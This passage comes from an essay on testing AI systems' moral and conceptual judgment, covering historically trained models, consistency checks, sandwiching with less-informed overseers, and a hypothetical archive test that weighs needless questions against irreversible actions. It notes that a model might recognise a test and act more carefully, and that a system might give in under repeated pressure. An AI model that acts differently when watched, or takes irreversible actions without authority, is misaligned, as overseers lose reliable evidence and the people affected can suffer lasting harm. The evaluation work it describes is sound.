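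Measured leakage is low. Under lenient grading, one version of TypewriterLM correctly described 0.6% of events after its cutoff. But it described only 20.3% of events before the cutoff, so its weak recall may hide some leaks. Luo and colleagues say that leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern values. Talkie's developers used modern Claude models as judge and conversation partner, and after this training an earlier version of talkie was "speaking in listicles".

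Dating the training texts correctly wouldn't remove the influence of the present either. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk proposing such models, points out that people preserve the texts they care about. If libraries kept more abolitionist pamphlets than defenses of slavery, a model trained only on texts from that era would still lean towards the view that later prevailed.

### Grading against history

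A historical answer key also depends on which year's answers the testers use. If TypewriterLM answered that a wiretap isn't a search, that answer would match the Supreme Court's 1928 ruling but contradict its 1967 ruling.

PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve give more credit for resembling later centuries, which in practice treats later values as better, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral. Over shorter periods, that assumption can be badly wrong. Indiana passed a forced sterilization law in 1907, and about thirty other American states followed. A model given texts up to 1900 that predicted these laws would be a good forecaster, but nobody should use its predictions to decide who may have children.

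Testers also cannot rely on their general impression of the past. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people tend to overestimate how moral earlier generations were, though talking with a model trained on old texts reduced the error.

Historical cases are more useful when testers grade a model's reasons as well as its verdict. The wiretap case has a majority opinion and a dissent, so testers can check whether the model finds the main considerations on both sides. The disputes over brain death and embryo models could supply similar material. A model that found both sides' arguments but favored the side that lost would be more useful to an ethics committee than one that found only the winning side's arguments.

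### Testing the process

Testers can also examine what the system does before anyone has ruled. Clarification benchmarks do this for requests with missing details. A simulation of the ward could run for two weeks while the surgeon repeats his request every day, the man who needs a kidney gets worse, and the committee doesn't reply. The system should leave the kidneys alone, keep the suspension equipment running and press the committee for a decision. A single question about the ward wouldn't reveal a system that refuses at first but gives in a few days later.

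The system's answers should also survive rewording. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a general way to test this. If some inputs are related in a way $P$, then a correct model $f$ must give answers related in a way $Q$:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

For example, rotating a chessboard doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela Chess Zero, a program far better at chess than any human, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting 200,000 random positions changed its rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. A search for positions that it rates inconsistently found up to nine times more failures, so random testing can make a system look more reliable than it is. A similar check found that GPT-3.5, an old language model, was sometimes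 more likely to grant a suspect bail if he had committed more crimes.

Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists, so a contradiction proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. On the ward, a contradiction would instead prove that the system has no stable view of its own and that whoever phrases the question can determine the answer. This is a realistic worry. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday dilemmas from four models that are now old. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the story had a different narrator. Flips were most common when the models blamed nobody.

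Some changes to a case should change the answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that people's moral judgments depend on context, including how close the people involved are to each other. Testers therefore need to vary both details that shouldn't matter, such as a patient's bed number, and details that might, such as whether she will keep her memories. If they varied only the first kind, a system that ignored both would look consistent.

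### Overseers who know less than the graders

Testers can check whether the system's questions help people reach a good decision, which a process test doesn't show, by choosing a subject that experts understand and ordinary overseers don't. This design is known as *sandwiching*. For example, volunteers who have never heard of embryo models could oversee a system that runs a simulated laboratory. The system would have to notice when the word "embryo" no longer fit, explain the problem and ask the volunteers to decide. Specialists would later grade the volunteers' decisions and, for comparison, those of a second group who worked without the system.

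If the first group did much better, that would be good evidence that the system can explain an unfamiliar concept without misleading people. But the specialists disagree about embryo models too, so the testers should record how the specialists split on each case and give less weight to cases where the split is close. The system may also have learned the specialists' explanations from their own writing, which it couldn't do for suspension.

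### A complete test with invented numbers

Suppose an archive has a rule never to pulp an original. In its records, every original was both the earliest copy of a text and in the author's handwriting. Testers write 200 cases. In 100 of them, they splinter the concept of an original by separating the two features, for instance by having a clerk write the earliest copy and the author a later one. The other 100 are ordinary. The system can pulp each manuscript, store it, or ask a panel of archivists about it. It also predicts how the panel would rule on the disputed manuscripts. The archivists rule after the test, without seeing the predictions.

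The system gets one point for each gap it notices, each ordinary case it handles without a needless question, each gap in which it does nothing irreversible, and each correct prediction. The maximum is 400.

| | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Missed gaps | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Needless questions | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Irreversible actions in gaps | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
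| Agreement with the later ruling | 62 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Total score | 320 | 320 |

The totals are equal, but the bold system destroyed nine times as many disputed manuscripts. Which system is better depends on the stakes and on how rare gaps are. If the archive handles 10,000 manuscripts a year and 100 are disputed, the cautious system will destroy 2 of those and ask 2,970 needless questions, while the bold one will destroy 18 and ask 495. Ignoring the other measures, the cautious system is better if losing one disputed manuscript is worse than about 155 needless questions ($2{,}475 / 16$). An archive might be unsure whether it is, but a hospital deciding about kidneys shouldn't be. The hospital would still have to make sure that thousands of needless questions didn't lead its staff to approve everything.

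Developers should therefore report the four results separately and set a limit on irreversible actions that applies regardless of the other results. To enforce a strict limit, they also need to test more than 100 gaps, because a system that acts irreversibly in 3% of gaps still has about a 5% chance of taking no irreversible action in 100 of them.

Agreement with the panel deserves the least weight. If each case has two possible rulings, random guessing would match the panel about 50 times, so neither system did much better than chance. Where the archivists split seven to five, a system that sided with the five hasn't clearly made a mistake. Even unanimous archivists may be wrong, as whole courts and professions have been.

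### Recognizable tests and missing concepts

If half the cases contain the same neat conflict, a capable model might infer that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. Testers could instead hide planted cases in the archive's real work and have someone intercept the manuscripts before the machine pulps them. This is more realistic but much slower. If one case in 100 contains a planted gap, the system has to handle 10,000 cases to encounter 100 gaps.

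Testers also can't deliberately create a gap that they don't understand. They could partly get around this by training a model only on texts from before 1890 and seeing whether it arrives at anything like the modern concept of privacy. Such models are currently too weak for this test. When Luo and colleagues asked TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training texts end in 1875, about events from before that cutoff, it got none fully right.

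A stronger model might succeed, and the graders would recognize privacy because they already have the concept. If the hospital system came up with an equally useful idea about suspended patients, the committee would have nothing to compare it with and might mark it as an error.
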